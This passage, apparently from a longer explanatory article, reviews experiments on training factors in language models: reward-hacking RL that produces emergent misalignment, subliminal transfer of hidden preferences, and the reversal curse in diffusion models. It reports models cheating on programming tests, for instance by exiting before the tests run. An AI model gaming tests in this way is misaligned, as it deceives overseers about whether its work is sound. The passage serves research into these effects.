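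Further tests support this explanation. An instruction that described the behaviour in question reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar one that left the behaviour out had no effect. Another model was trained to answer in Spanish whenever it read "You are Bob". After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction about Spanish. A matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters was less successful. The effect of an instruction during training therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training data.

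Jose and Stastny compared an instruction with documents that conveyed much the same message. They trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward only by cheating, such as by making its program exit before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in unrelated situations. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable kept their misalignment close to that of models that had never cheated. In another experiment, the researchers left out this instruction and instead trained the model on about 56,000 documents describing cheating as compatible with good behaviour before reinforcement learning began. The model endorsed this view when questioned, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment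 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

The reward and most of the message stayed the same throughout, but the outcome depended on whether the model received the message as an instruction during training or had read it in documents beforehand. Documents could steer the outcome in another experiment, where they linked cheating to a style of moral reasoning that the model did not already associate with it. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one model in one setting, and they cite another team that found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

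Subliminal learning also depends on the context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction before each example. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same instruction, but in only 12.9% when the test used no instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. Testing with only one of these prompts would have given a misleading picture of what the student had learned.

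### Changing the loss

Diffusion language models allow the converse test, because they learn from ordinary text with a different loss. During training, a program hides random tokens, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion weights.

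The next-token loss leaves its clearest mark in the "reversal curse". Suppose a model learns from the sentence "Olaf Berg is the author of *The Glass Harbour*", and a user later asks who the author of *The Glass Harbour* is. Models trained on next-token prediction often fail at this, even if they can say what Olaf Berg wrote. If A is the name and B the title, the next-token loss for the sentence is roughly

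−log P(A) − log P(B | A)

which contains no term for the probability of A given B. When a diffusion model's training hides the name but not the title, its loss is −log P(A | B), which is exactly the missing term. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a proof that in a simplified one-layer network, next-token training on "A is B" strengthens the connection from A to B but not the one from B to A.

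LLaDA performed about equally well in both directions, and it beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse order. But the different loss alone does not remove the problem. Filling the gap in "___ is the author of *The Glass Harbour*" is a slightly different task from continuing "The author of *The Glass Harbour* is". *DiffER* (2026) tested diffusion models on such reversals and found 92% baseline accuracy, which fell when the questions used different wording or the training data gave the facts in only one direction. The paper concludes that a full solution also requires changes to the training strategy and the data.

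For most other purposes, the change of loss made little difference. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, reports that LLaDA was about as accurate as LLaMA-3 8B, a next-token model of the same size, on 15 standard tasks. But *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA trailed the stronger next-token models Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. That paper presents a successor, iLLaDA, which did better on average than earlier diffusion models of its type.

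These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the architecture and training text also differed. LLaDA lets each position use later tokens as well as earlier ones, while next-token models allow only earlier ones, and its developers used their own collection of text. Which loss is better may also depend on the data. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* cites studies in which diffusion models did better than next-token models when text was scarce and training had to repeat it. If next-token models do better when text is plentiful, neither loss is better in general, just as neither type of plant was taller at every temperature.

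Experiments on subliminal learning come closer to changing the loss alone. In one, Tang and colleagues trained a student model on the next-token probabilities of a teacher with a preference for bears. When they left 43 spellings of animal names out of the loss, the preference passed on much less strongly but did not disappear.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of responses, one marked as better, from an existing collection to favour a hidden preference, and trained student models on them. They varied one number in the loss, β, which sets how strongly training holds the student close to its original behaviour. The students did not acquire the preference when β was small, but they did when it was larger. Within this experiment, the loss was therefore an actual difference maker. The direction of the effect is unexpected, since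 one might think that holding a model closer to its original behaviour would protect it from hidden influences.

### How far did each factor vary?

Feng and colleagues also used two methods to fine-tune copies of one model on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When training could change every weight, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training left the original weights alone and adjusted only a small add-on, called an adapter, that could change each layer in just one direction, the student named the cat 87% of the time. Two researchers who each used only one of these methods would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much the numbers influenced the student.

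Nief and colleagues varied the size of the adapter and found that the hidden preference transferred best at intermediate sizes. Feng and colleagues traced this pattern to the learning rate, which needs to be higher for smaller adapters. When they chose the best learning rate for each size, transfer was strongest with the smallest adapter and fell steadily as adapters grew. They also found that a student whose weights could all change did acquire the preference when trained on far more number sequences.

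Tang and colleagues' results are easy to misread in a similar way. Sharing starting weights mattered more than sharing the order of the training text in the Pythia models, but slightly less than sharing the training text itself in OLMo. The families may really differ, but the Pythia comparison only shuffled the text, while the OLMo comparison replaced it with other text, which is a much bigger change.

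The same problem arises in biology, where DNA is more specific than splicing if a comparison allows two mutations and less specific if it allows none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 6,000 checkpoints are good evidence that the text affects the relation between losses more than the choice between Llama and Mamba does, but they can't be used to compare the text with the loss formula, which was the same for every model. If the researchers had included even one model trained with the sign of its loss reversed, the loss formula would have made the largest difference in the experiment.
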